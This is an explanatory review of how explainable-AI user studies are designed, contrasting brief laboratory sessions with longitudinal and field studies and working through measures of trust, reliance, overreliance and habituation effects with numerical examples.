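# Evaluating explanations of AI systems over time and in real use, compared with single-session laboratory studies

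## How does a laboratory session differ from a study over time or in real use?

Explainable AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to show users why an AI system produced an output. An explanation might be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a set of similar examples or a written reason. For example, a bank clerk might see that a credit model marked an applicant as risky mainly because of two missed payments, or a programmer might read why an assistant suggested changing a line of code. Supporters expect explanations to help people understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and catch their mistakes. Researchers test these expectations with user studies, in which people make decisions with the system's help while the researchers record their decisions and their opinions of the system.

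Most studies that test AI explanations with people are single-session studies, in which each participant uses the system once, usually for under two hours. But their conclusions are usually about people who will work with a system for months, grow used to it and see it fail. Two other kinds of study come closer to that situation. A longitudinal study follows the same people through repeated use over days, weeks or longer. A field study observes people who use a system for their own purposes in its ordinary setting. If the researchers randomly assign what users see, the field study is also a field experiment.

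### A typical session

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a session close to the standard pattern. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid each $4. The tasks used two public datasets that were already common in machine-learning research. With one, a set of records of criminal defendants, participants judged whether a defendant reoffended within two years. With the other, drawn from the US census, they judged whether a person earned more than a set income. Each participant worked with one dataset under one of three conditions: no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing facts about the person that were enough on their own to determine the prediction.

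After the instructions and ten practice cases, participants completed 50 test cases. For each one, they read a description, chose between two answers, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and immediately learned whether their answer was correct. The session ended with a brief questionnaire on demographics and strategies. The median participant finished the practice and test cases in 18 minutes.

On the census cases, people with an AI prediction did better than people without one, and adding an explanation produced no significant gain beyond that. On the defendant cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between any conditions. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI.

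This design lets a researcher attribute a difference in accuracy to the prediction or the explanation, because the groups differ only in what appears on the screen. The right answer to every case is also known in advance. But the design has no before-and-after comparison. The main comparison uses each person's average over 50 cases, so the first explanation a participant saw counts as much as the fiftieth. Participants are also corrected immediately after every decision, which most workplaces cannot do. A lender learns years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

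The AI systems in that experiment were small classifiers, correct in about 84 percent of the census cases and 69 percent of the defendant cases, and its results may not apply to systems that write their reasons in prose. Later work on such systems has kept almost the same session format. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations written by large language models, recruited 320 people on Prolific, another online recruiting platform, and paid them $5 each. Participants worked through six practice cases and 20 test cases, then rated the system's usability and persuasiveness and answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Most finished within 20 minutes.

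People usually take part in laboratory sessions for money, as the review *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes of crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online. They have nothing else at stake in their answers. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) adds that many of the tasks come from medicine, finance or the courts and require expertise, but experts seldom take part.

### Duration and setting

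People often call the alternative to a laboratory session a "long-term, real-world study", which combines two properties that can occur separately. Duration is how long the same people keep using the system. Setting is whether they use it for their own purposes, with their usual duties and consequences, or on a task set by a researcher. The four examples below all concern one imaginary tool, which marks suspicious spots on skin photographs and gives a reason for each mark.

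| | Task set by a researcher | Own work in its ordinary setting |
|---|---|---|
| **One session** | 200 crowd workers judge 30 photographs online in 25 minutes | A researcher watches one shift in a hospital clinic and notes which marks the doctors accept |
| **Repeated use** | The same 200 people log in every evening for a week and judge 30 new photographs each time | Twelve doctors use the tool on their own patients for nine months while the software logs every decision |

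The week of evening sessions is longitudinal, but it is not a field study, because no patient is waiting for the answer. The single shift in the clinic is a field study because it involves real patients in a real setting, but it doesn't show change over time unless the researcher comes back. If the clinic randomly chose which six of the twelve doctors saw the tool's reasons, the nine-month study would be a field experiment.

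Repeated use lets researchers see people form habits and forget what they learned on the first day, and it gives rare errors time to occur. A real setting adds time pressure, responsibility and a freedom to ignore the tool that paid participants hardly have. The distinction between repeated use and a real setting matters most when two results disagree. Suppose the reasons help crowd workers in their 25 minutes but don't help the doctors over nine months. The benefit may have faded with repeated use, or the reasons may never have helped doctors. Only a study in one of the other two cells, such as the week of evening sessions, could help to show which explanation is right.

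The number of cases is also a poor substitute for duration. Participants who see fifty cases over ten weeks, rather than in 18 minutes, have time to forget things and talk with colleagues, and the software may be updated in the meantime.

### Three levels of evaluation

The best-known classification of ways to test explanations, from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), covers the setting of a test but not its duration. It has three levels. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the model or explanation, such as how few inputs it uses, and treats it as a stand-in for quality. In human-grounded evaluation, people, usually lay people, do a simplified task, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the system's output. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do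 the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Alufaisan and colleagues classify their own experiment as human-grounded.

A study can meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of the top level without being long or taking place in real use. The definition specifies who takes part and what they do, and it explicitly allows a simpler or partial task so that the experiment takes less time and more experts agree to join. A study in which twenty radiologists read archived scans for one afternoon would meet it in full. Doshi-Velez and Kim do discuss time, but they mean how many seconds or hours a user can spend on understanding one explanation.

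Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, worked with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases for a large merchant. In an earlier experiment with the same analysts, explanations had appeared to improve accuracy. To match the analysts' actual job, the researchers replaced that experiment's even split of fraudulent and honest purchases with the actual fraud rate of 15 percent. They also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague and scored decisions by the revenue lost to mistakes. Under these conditions, the gain from explanations disappeared. The model's risk score on its own cut the average time per decision from 79 to 51 seconds. Adding explanations from any of three common methods raised the average to between 58 and 67 seconds without significantly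 improving decisions. Lists of randomly chosen inputs, presented as explanations, did about as well as the real ones.

Making the task more realistic thus reversed a conclusion. But the purchases dated from 2019, so the analysts' answers did not affect any customer's payment, and the study was not designed to examine the effect of time. The analysts were slower with the first explanation method they saw than with the random lists, which came near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations as the experiment went on. This is plausible, but every analyst saw the conditions in the same order, so the data cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations' content.

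### What the studies measure

Four outcomes recur throughout this research, and a change in one over time need not mean a change in the others.

Trust is a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because they expect it to perform. Most research on AI borrows John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust in automation, which likewise requires that the user face some uncertainty and have something to lose. By that standard, a task that pays $5 may involve little trust. Researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires. The most common one has 12 items, seven worded as trust and five as distrust, and many researchers average them into a single score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people who watched examples of trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The single score fitted the answers poorly, while separate scores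 for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A user may therefore become warier of a system without a matching drop in trust, and a single average would not show which of the two had changed.

The timing of a trust questionnaire matters as much as its wording. In the experiment in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants rated their trust after seeing three code changes under a given condition, in sessions that averaged 38 minutes. Such a rating is a first impression, which may be accurate, but trust concerns the system as a whole and builds up with experience.

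A mental model is a user's set of beliefs about how the system works and when it fails. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and found two ways of measuring mental models. Researchers either ask people how well they understand the system or have them predict its output for a new input, which is called forward simulation. Explanations tended to improve people's sense of understanding, but their effect on tested understanding was mixed. Forward simulation is also limited because hardly anyone's job consists of predicting a model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which how well people predicted the system's output did not indicate how well they made decisions with its help.

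Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that it can differ from trust, since a user short of time may follow a system they distrust and a confident expert may overrule one they trust. The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's recommendation. If participants decide alone before seeing the advice, researchers can also compute a switching rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

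Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was correct. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice.

### One hundred cases

A hypothetical user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that gives 80 correct and 20 wrong recommendations. Overreliance is the share of the 20 wrong recommendations that the user follows, and underreliance is the share of the 80 correct ones that the user rejects. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision.

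In the first week, the user follows 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so underreliance is 5 percent (4 of 80) and overreliance is 20 percent (4 of 20). Six months later, on a similar set of 100 cases, the same user follows 64 of the correct recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. The last row of the table shows a user who accepts every recommendation.

| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct final decisions |
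|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 76 | 4 | 80% | 5% | 20% | 92% |
| Sixth month | 64 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement is 80 percent at both dates. A researcher who logged nothing else would report stable reliance, although both kinds of failure have become four times as frequent and the user now follows wrong advice exactly as often as correct advice. The arithmetic behind this is short. Write U for underreliance and O for overreliance, both as fractions:

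agreement = 0.8 × (1 − U) + 0.2 × O

correct decisions = 0.8 × (1 − U) + 0.2 × (1 − O)

If agreement stays fixed, U and O must rise or fall together, and O moves four times as far because wrong recommendations are a quarter as common as correct ones. Schoeffer and colleagues make the same point with ten recommendations, seven of them correct. A person who follows seven of the ten can get anywhere from 40 to 100 percent of the decisions right, depending on which seven they follow.

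Accuracy alone can also mislead. If the user in the sixth month stopped judging the AI's advice and accepted all of it, correct decisions would rise from 68 to 80 percent. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree more often would produce that gain, which would look like better judgement. Agreement with the AI can also reveal little about its effect on the quality of decisions. Campagner (2026) examined medical decisions on MRI scans, ECGs, X-rays and endoscopies and found agreement of up to 81 percent, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied considerably between fields.

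Overreliance can also be calculated in more than one way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) collects definitions for studies in which people decide before seeing the advice. These definitions divide by the number of initial disagreements. Suppose the user in the sixth month initially disagrees with 26 of the correct recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, then switches to the system's answer in ten cases of each kind. The final decisions are the same as in the table, but overreliance is now 10 out of 40, or 25 percent, and underreliance is 16 out of 40, or 40 percent. The user's main fault is now rejecting good advice, rather than following bad advice as under the earlier method. Part of the difference comes from six cases in which the user had independently made the same mistake as the system, which the earlier method counts as overreliance and this one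 excludes.

The second method suits a laboratory better than a workplace. Schoeffer and colleagues observe that many real decisions include no independent judgement before the advice appears, and that asking for one may anchor people to their first answer. A workplace log will often contain only the recommendation and the final decision. This is enough to measure agreement, but to measure overreliance and underreliance, someone must also establish whether the system was right in each case.

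## How rare are long and real-world studies, and why?

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's advice, with or without an explanation. Its search for trials from January 2023 to June 2026 found 274, reported in 246 papers. Three quarters of them (206) were run in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, and the other 68 were run in real deployments. In every trial, at least some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (19 percent) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the researchers removed the algorithm.

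Probably even fewer trials followed people over weeks. The 51 include any trial that measured change from earlier decisions to later ones, even within the same hour. The median trial asked each person for only 28 decisions, and participants in the study by Alufaisan and colleagues made 60 in 18 minutes. If analyses of change over time were as common in real deployments as in other trials, only about 13 of the 68 trials in real deployments would have included one.

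In this rapid review, an AI search tool, Elicit, found and screened the papers, and Wang then checked the data it had extracted. Wang changed the tool's entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials, in 22 cases from no to yes, so the figure of 51 depends heavily on one person's reading. The entry criteria also exclude studies that follow workers through a deployment without random assignment, and experiments in which everyone receives AI advice and only the explanation varies. Both kinds of study matter for explanations.

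*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging figure. Of the 46 user studies it reviewed from 2012 to mid-2022, 63 percent measured trust more than once, but they took the repeated measurements during the task. In some experiments on automated driving, researchers derived a continuous measure of trust from how participants drove. Such data can show how trust responds to an event on the road, but not how someone feels about the car after six months of commuting. Most of the studies used simple laboratory tasks, and two thirds recruited people without expertise in the task. Only three were not controlled experiments, and they used interviews, design sessions and users thinking aloud.

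Reviews of explanation studies sort them mainly by features other than length or setting. Rong and colleagues group 97 papers by what the researchers measured, the type of explanation and whether each participant saw one condition or several. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, classify the measures used in 65 user studies and match them to users with different levels of AI expertise. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, come closer to counting real use by labelling the AI application in each of 73 papers as "real-world" or "playground". However, they use "real-world" to mean that the system addresses a real problem, so an online experiment with invented loan applications could qualify even if no participant was seeking a loan. They also accept mock-ups in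 place of working AI systems.

Such reviews can also miss long deployments because of their inclusion criteria. Kim and colleagues included only studies that compared at least two conditions. An organisation that introduces an explanation feature may well give all its staff the same one, and a study of that deployment would then be excluded. There may therefore be somewhat more long studies than these reviews suggest, but the total is probably still low, since user studies of any kind are uncommon in this field. Mangold and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in five papers on explainable AI included an evaluation with users.

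### A planned study in Brazilian clinics

Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) designed a study that would have been both long and set in real work. In *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier longitudinal study of how explanations affect end users, meaning people who use an AI system without being AI specialists. The users were technicians at Portal Telemedicina, a Brazilian healthcare organisation, who record electrocardiograms for physicians to read later. About 7.5 percent of the exams at its clinics are of low quality. Physicians often discover this only after the patient has left, and many patients live in remote regions and must travel back for a second exam.

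Lucic and colleagues built a classifier that flags poor recordings while the patient is still in the clinic. To choose an explanation, they interviewed two executives, three developers and four technicians for about an hour each. All nine found saliency maps useful. These heatmaps colour the parts of the recording that contributed most to the flag. The researchers planned the longitudinal study to find out whether the maps would also improve technicians' work over time.

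The plan had three conditions: the flag alone, the flag with a map, and no AI. Each of six clinics would work under two of the conditions, switching halfway through. Two clinics would test each pair of conditions, in opposite orders. At every flag, technicians would record whether they agreed with it and whether they repeated the exam. In an emergency, they might agree with the flag but have no time to repeat the exam. Physicians would judge the quality of the exams, which would show how many repeats were necessary and how many faulty exams the technicians had caught. The technicians would fill in a questionnaire at the start, after the switch and at the end.

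The classifier's test results suggest how often technicians would have seen an explanation. When faulty exams appeared at their natural rate, the classifier found 42 percent of them, and 68 percent of its flags were correct. Out of 1,000 exams, 75 would be faulty and the classifier would flag about 46, of which 15 would be false alarms. It would miss the other 43 or 44 faulty exams and show nothing for them. A technician who records 20 exams a day would therefore see about one explanation a day and one false alarm every three or four days.

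The 2022 paper describes the experiment as future work, so it doesn't show whether the clinics ever ran the study. Even at the planning stage, the experiment faced several of the obstacles that make such studies rare.

### Access and private records

A field study needs an organisation that will let researchers change or record what its staff see. Insiders often provide this access. The electrocardiogram plan had ten authors, two of whom worked at Portal Telemedicina. The fraud study by Amarasinghe and colleagues had nine, four of whom worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Access is harder to get without such colleagues, but working with them means depending on a partner with an interest in the result.

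Even when researchers have permission, users may be hard to reach. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the development of explanations for a model that predicts when a turbine's brake pads will fail. The researchers, one of whom worked at the turbmine operator, ScottishPower Renewables, had learned from an earlier project with child-welfare call screeners that users have limited time for evaluations and that laboratory sessions often fall outside working hours. They now work mainly through "bridges", their term for employees who connect the developers with the specialists. At ScottishPower Renewables, the bridges are a team of data analysts who must approve the tool before the engineers use it. This saves the engineers' time, but the researchers hear about problems partly through the analysts instead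 of directly from the engineers.

The pool of experts is often tiny, as with the three analysts in the fraud study, and even a willing organisation can supply only the people it employs for the task. Rong and colleagues point to an analysis of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had only five to ten experts.

Records of real use usually belong to the organisation using the system. Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the name of the online merchant so that they could discuss their results in detail, and Portal Telemedicina's exams come from a proprietary database. Companies have understandable reasons to keep such records private, since logs of overreliance can reveal their costly mistakes. But other researchers then cannot re-examine the data, and some results may never be shared outside the company.

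### People who leave

Participants drop out of any study that lasts for weeks. If those who leave trust the system more or less than those who stay, the average rating can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people start using a system, and half rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and half at 3. Two months later, ten of the trusting users and thirty of the sceptical ones have stopped using it, and everyone else gives the same rating as before. The average has risen from 4.0 to 4.3, and a researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that trust grows with use.

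An employee at Portal Telemedicina described some users who think AI doesn't work and others who leave their work to it. If the sceptics ignored the flags and skipped the later questionnaires, most answers in the final round would come from the enthusiasts. Comparing only people who answered every time would remove the false increase in trust, but it would still leave out the users whose trust may have fallen most.

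A single session largely avoids this problem because people rarely leave halfway through 20 minutes of paid work. In a workplace, someone can also stop using the tool without leaving the study. They keep their job and appear in every log, but they no longer look at the explanations.

### Systems that change

Participants in a laboratory study all use the same version of a system, but over several months developers will want to improve it. Portal Telemedicina considered its classifier good enough for a first version, although it missed more than half of the faulty exams. If an update in the third month had helped it find more of them, and technicians had then followed more of its flags, it would have been hard to tell whether they had learned to use the tool or the tool had improved. Zytek and colleagues similarly planned to add and remove explanation screens as feedback arrived, which is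 sensible product development but makes it difficult to tell which explanation a later result applies to.

Researchers could freeze the system for the whole study, as Wang and Baiocchi assume in their statistical framework. Staff would then have to work for months with a version that its developers already know how to improve. Wang and Baiocchi add that large language models don't meet this assumption, because their output depends on what the user types and they can adapt as they gather information about the user's preferences and goals. In a long study of such a system, the user and the system may each change in response to the other.

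### Answers that arrive late or never

Measuring overreliance requires a correct answer for each case. In the electrocardiogram plan, a physician provides that answer after the technician has acted. To judge whether a repeated exam was necessary, the physician would also have to assess the discarded first recording, which normal care doesn't require.

In other settings, the user's decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a merchant lets a fraudulent purchase through, the card's owner disputes the charge, but if an analyst wrongly blocks an honest purchase, the customer may just shop elsewhere and the mistake may go unrecorded. Similarly, once technicians have replaced a worn brake pad on a wind turbine, nobody can observe whether it would have failed within the predicted time. The records therefore contain more evidence about some kinds of mistakes than others, and the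 balance shifts if users begin to follow more or fewer warnings.

Users face the same gaps. A technician who never hears what the physician thought of a recording can work with the system for a year without learning where it tends to fail.

### Colleagues who talk

Random assignment works best when one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's behaviour. Wang and Baiocchi note that healthcare staff may influence each other's view of an algorithm, for better or worse. For example, a doctor who sees explanations may learn from them that the system tends to misread a certain type of scan, and tell a colleague in the group without explanations. The colleague then benefits from the explanations too, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

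Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole workplaces to a condition, but only 11 of the 274 trials did so. Lucic and colleagues chose this design because they could not feasibly assign individual technicians. But people in the same clinic share managers, machines and patients, so ten technicians in one clinic provide less information than ten technicians in ten clinics. The usual correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people per clinic and r is the correlation between the results of people in the same clinic. With 60 technicians in six clinics and a correlation of just 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, which leaves the equivalent of about 41 independent technicians. With only six clinics, there is also a fair risk that one unusual clinic will skew the result.

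In some workplaces, it isn't clear whose reliance researchers should measure. At the wind-farm operator, data analysts notice a warning and write a summary, engineers decide what to do, and a team at the site investigates. An explanation that persuades the analysts may never reach the site team.

### The ethics of errors and missing explanations

Laboratory researchers can decide when a system fails. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an experiment in which de Visser and colleagues lowered a system's reliability from 100 percent to 67, 50 and then 0 percent, measuring trust along the way. Mehrotra and colleagues also report Miller's argument that researchers must vary how trustworthy a system is to establish that an intervention has brought people's trust into line with it.

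Deliberately planting errors quickly becomes unacceptable in real use. In a Brazilian clinic, flagging a good recording on purpose would put a patient through an unnecessary second exam, and suppressing a correct flag could send a patient home with an unreadable recording. Researchers could plant errors in archived exams without harming anyone, but then the technicians would no longer be doing their own work. Field studies therefore mostly have to wait for natural errors. These tend to occur in difficult cases, so if trust falls after an error, the difficulty of the case may be part of the reason.

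Withholding explanations is easier to justify while nobody knows whether they help. Under the electrocardiogram plan, four of the six clinics would have spent half the study without AI, which is how they already worked. Withholding explanations becomes harder to justify once staff depend on them. The law can also restrict this. Kim and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires that the people affected by automated decisions be given meaningful information about the logic used. A European bank therefore could not freely assign half of its rejected applicants to receive no reason. Because the requirement concerns people affected by decisions, it leaves more room for experiments on professional users.

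### How many errors does a user meet?

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is to study the effects of its errors. Suppose someone handles 20 cases a day with a system that is wrong in 2 percent of them. In 20 working days, they see 400 cases and about 8 errors, or one every two and a half days. They will notice only some of these errors. The table assumes they notice one in four and that errors occur independently. Its first row uses 28 decisions, the number in the median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review.

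| Period | Cases | Expected errors | Chance of meeting none | Expected noticed errors | Chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median trial | 28 | 0.6 | 57% | 0.1 | 87% |
| First working week | 100 | 2 | 13% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20 working days | 400 | 8 | under 0.1% | 2 | 13% |

More than half of the participants in a session of 28 cases would never encounter an error. Even after a month of daily work, about one user in eight would not have noticed any.

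These numbers determine how many people a study needs. Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations reduce overreliance from 50 to 40 percent of wrong recommendations. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

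The first bracket reflects the chosen error risks, the second the random variation in the two percentages, and the denominator the size of the difference. If each user sees 8 errors in a month, 385 errors require 49 users in each group for that month. But a person who accepts one wrong recommendation is more likely to accept the next, so one user's responses are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, the correction from the clinic example is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, which raises the requirement to 116 users in each group, or 232 in total. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers, and the fraud study had three.

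Detecting change over time is harder because each user encounters only about two errors a week, so one person's weekly overreliance can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. To detect a rise from 40 to 50 percent between the first week and the fourth, researchers would need about 385 errors in each of those weeks, or roughly 190 users who all see the same type of explanation. The exact number depends on how consistently each person behaves, but most expert studies have far fewer users.

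A laboratory study can use a system that is wrong one time in five, so that 40 cases include 8 errors. Collecting the same evidence about how people respond to errors then takes less than half an hour. However, people who see a mistake every few minutes have good reason to check each answer, and they may stop checking if mistakes come only every two or three days.

The events themselves can be even rarer than the system's errors. Zytek and colleagues planned to collect data for one to three months, but only about one brakepad failure occurs per month across all the turbines in their project. At that rate, three months would pass without a failure by chance about 5 percent of the time. They therefore considered other measures. Total turbine downtime matters most to the company, but many things besides the tool affect it. They found a more promising measure in the share of alerts that engineers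 investigate further, which is practical to track and, in their view, captures the quality of decisions. However, this share is close to an agreement rate, and it could rise because engineers were investigating more false alarms.

### Cost and publication

The 2026 single-session study of written explanations paid 320 people $5 each, or $1,600 in total. Paying the same people for a similar session on each of 20 days would cost $32,000, not counting replacements for those who drop out. Experts cost more per hour, and their employers also lose their working time. Wang and Baiocchi found that trials with more people tended to have fewer decisions per person. They suggest that researchers trade one for the other to gain statistical power. With a fixed budget, a researcher studying an average effect can spread the decisions over many people, but one studying habits needs many decisions from each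 person.

Combining several small field studies could reduce the burden on each, but this requires compatible measures. A trust score from six clinics, for example, is hard to combine with one from a wind farm if the two questionnaires measure different things. Kim and colleagues found that only 19 of the 73 papers they examined used an evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other paper.

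Publication incentives probably favour short studies too, although the evidence is indirect. A researcher can finish several online experiments in the time one deployment takes, and a deployment may end without a usable comparison. Researchers can also publish before the long-term evaluation begins. The electrocardiogram plan and the wind-turbine project both appeared as workshop papers at major machine-learning conferences before either team had started its evaluation.

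## How can a study separate first use from long use?

To measure the effect of repeated use, researchers need to compare people on the same date who differ only in how much they have used the system. A longer study does not by itself isolate this effect, because other things also change over time. Suppose that in January, clinic staff who see an AI system's advice make the right decision 10 percentage points more often than colleagues who don't, but by June the gap is only 3 points. The staff with advice may have stopped checking it, but their colleagues may also have improved through practice, or the clinic may have begun to see different patients.

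Wang and Baiocchi, who reviewed the 274 trials, define four effects in terms of such comparisons and propose an experiment that measures all four.

### Four effects

The definitions depend on each person's history. In the table, 1 means a decision with assistance, 0 means a decision without it, and the last digit is today's decision. The percentages are hypothetical.

| Group | History | Correct decisions today |
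|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | 0 0 … 0 0 | 70% |
| Assisted for the first time | 0 0 … 0 1 | 78% |
| Long assisted | 1 1 … 1 1 | 73% |
| Assistance just removed | 1 1 … 1 0 | 67% |

Each effect is a difference between two rows:

immediate effect = first time − never = 78 − 70 = +8 points

habituation effect = long assisted − first time = 73 − 78 = −5 points

global effect = long assisted − never = 73 − 70 = +3 points

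skilling effect = just removed − never = 67 − 70 = −3 points

The immediate effect is the difference assistance makes to someone who first receives it today. The habituation effect is the difference long exposure makes among people who all have assistance today. The global effect is the difference between always having assistance and never having it, which equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. The skilling effect is the difference that having had assistance until yesterday makes among people who all work alone today.

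In this example, assistance helps, but more than half of its initial benefit disappears with use, and people who lose the assistance do worse than if they had never had it. A negative skilling effect indicates deskilling, although Wang and Baiocchi say the evidence on whether AI causes deskilling is still at an early stage.

The habituation effect covers everything that exposure changes, including boredom, learning and misplaced confidence. Software companies use narrower terms. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty, in which an initial desire to use new technology fades, from primacy, in which engagement grows over time. If assistance helped only because it was new, the immediate effect would be positive and the habituation effect would cancel it out.

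Because the global effect is a sum, only six combinations of signs are possible when no effect is exactly zero.

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with use |
| + | − | + | Helps at once, less with use, but still helps |
| + | − | − | Helps at first but eventually does harm |
| − | + | + | Does harm at first but helps after practice |
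| − | + | − | Does harm at first, and practice undoes only part of it |
| − | − | − | Does harm at once, and more with use |

If assistance does harm at first but improves with practice, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic training before people use it on actual cases, or a simpler interface. If it helps at first and then loses value, they suggest refresher training, or showing advice only when it is likely to help.

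Researchers can't tell from the signs alone why a benefit faded. The loss of 5 points could occur because people accept all the advice or because they have stopped reading it. Wang and Baiocchi propose follow-up interviews to find out. Where the right answers are known, researchers can also calculate the four effects separately for overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance would rise if people had become uncritical, and underreliance if they had begun to ignore the system.

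The four effects also resolve the puzzle of the clinic. Suppose that in January, staff without advice got 66 percent of decisions right and staff with it got 76 percent. Everyone was new to the system, so the immediate and global effects were both 10 points. If the percentages in the first table describe June, the global effect has fallen by 7 points:

change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation effect = (8 − 10) + (−5) = −7 points

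Repeated exposure accounts for 5 of the 7 points. The other 2 come from something else, such as the practice that raised unassisted staff from 66 to 70 percent and so reduced how much the advice could add.

### Assumptions and the case of explanations

These definitions assume that the algorithm stays fixed and that one person's assignment doesn't affect another's decisions. In a workplace, updates can break the first condition, and conversations between colleagues can break the second. The definitions also assume that researchers assign assistance at random and that people don't change their behaviour in anticipation of a change. For example, an employee who knows that the tool will be removed on Monday may start practising without it on Friday, so it's better not to announce the schedule.

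Assistance must also affect outcomes only through the user's decisions. This is automatically true if the outcome is whether a decision was correct, but it can fail if the outcome is a patient's health. For example, a doctor might read an explanation aloud and persuade a patient to take a medicine that the doctor would have prescribed anyway. The patient would benefit from the explanation even though it didn't change the doctor's decision.

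Wang and Baiocchi's framework concerns whether people see an algorithm's recommendation. To adapt it to explanations, which their paper doesn't do, a study would need to show everyone the recommendation throughout and define "assistance" as the explanation that accompanies it. The global effect would then compare people who always had explanations with people who only ever saw recommendations.

People who have just lost their explanations still see recommendations, which changes the meaning of the skilling effect. If they do better than people who never had explanations, they have probably learned something they can use without explanations, such as which cases the system tends to get wrong. To measure how well they work without AI, researchers would have to remove the recommendations too.

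The adaptation also means that the comparison group has formed habits, because its members have received recommendations for six months without explanations. The immediate effect at that point is the effect of adding explanations to a familiar system. In a laboratory session, the recommendations and explanations are both new. A newcomer may read the explanations carefully to find out whether the system is any good, while an experienced user may already have decided and skip them. The two situations can therefore give different results, even though everyone is seeing explanations for the first time.

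A single session mainly estimates the immediate effect of any kind of assistance. A person making their first decision has had no previous exposure, so the habituation effect is zero and the global effect equals the immediate effect. In the clinic example, a session with newcomers in January would show a gain of 10 points, and a session in June with experienced staff who had never used the system would show a gain of 8. Neither session would show that staff who kept using the system ended up only 3 points ahead.

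### Randomising each decision

Some trials randomise each case, rather than each person, to be shown with or without advice. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 worked this way. Each person provides their own comparison, and the design needs fewer participants. These trials had a median of about 28 decision-makers, compared with about 100 in trials that randomised people. But the design can give the wrong answer if seeing advice in one case changes what people do in the next.

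Wang and Baiocchi demonstrate this with a simple model of automation bias, in which people agree more readily with advice as they see more of it. Without advice, a person's decision matches the system's hidden recommendation with some baseline probability. With advice, the probability of agreement is

baseline + immediate increase + exposure increase × past exposure

Past exposure is a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every decision:

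new exposure = m × old exposure + (1 − m) × (1 if the last decision had advice, otherwise 0)

The memory parameter m determines how quickly habits form. In the simplest version, m is 0 and only the previous decision matters.

Suppose the advice is correct 80 percent of the time, the baseline is 0.6, the immediate increase is 0.1 and the exposure increase is 0.2. In this model, people are as likely to agree with wrong advice as with correct advice. With two possible answers, someone who agrees with probability q is right with probability 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q).

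| Situation | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on this decision | 60% | 56% |
| Advice now, but not on the previous decision | 70% | 62% |
| Advice now and on the previous decision | 90% | 74% |

People who always have advice therefore settle at 74 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people who never have it, a long-run global effect of 18 percentage points.

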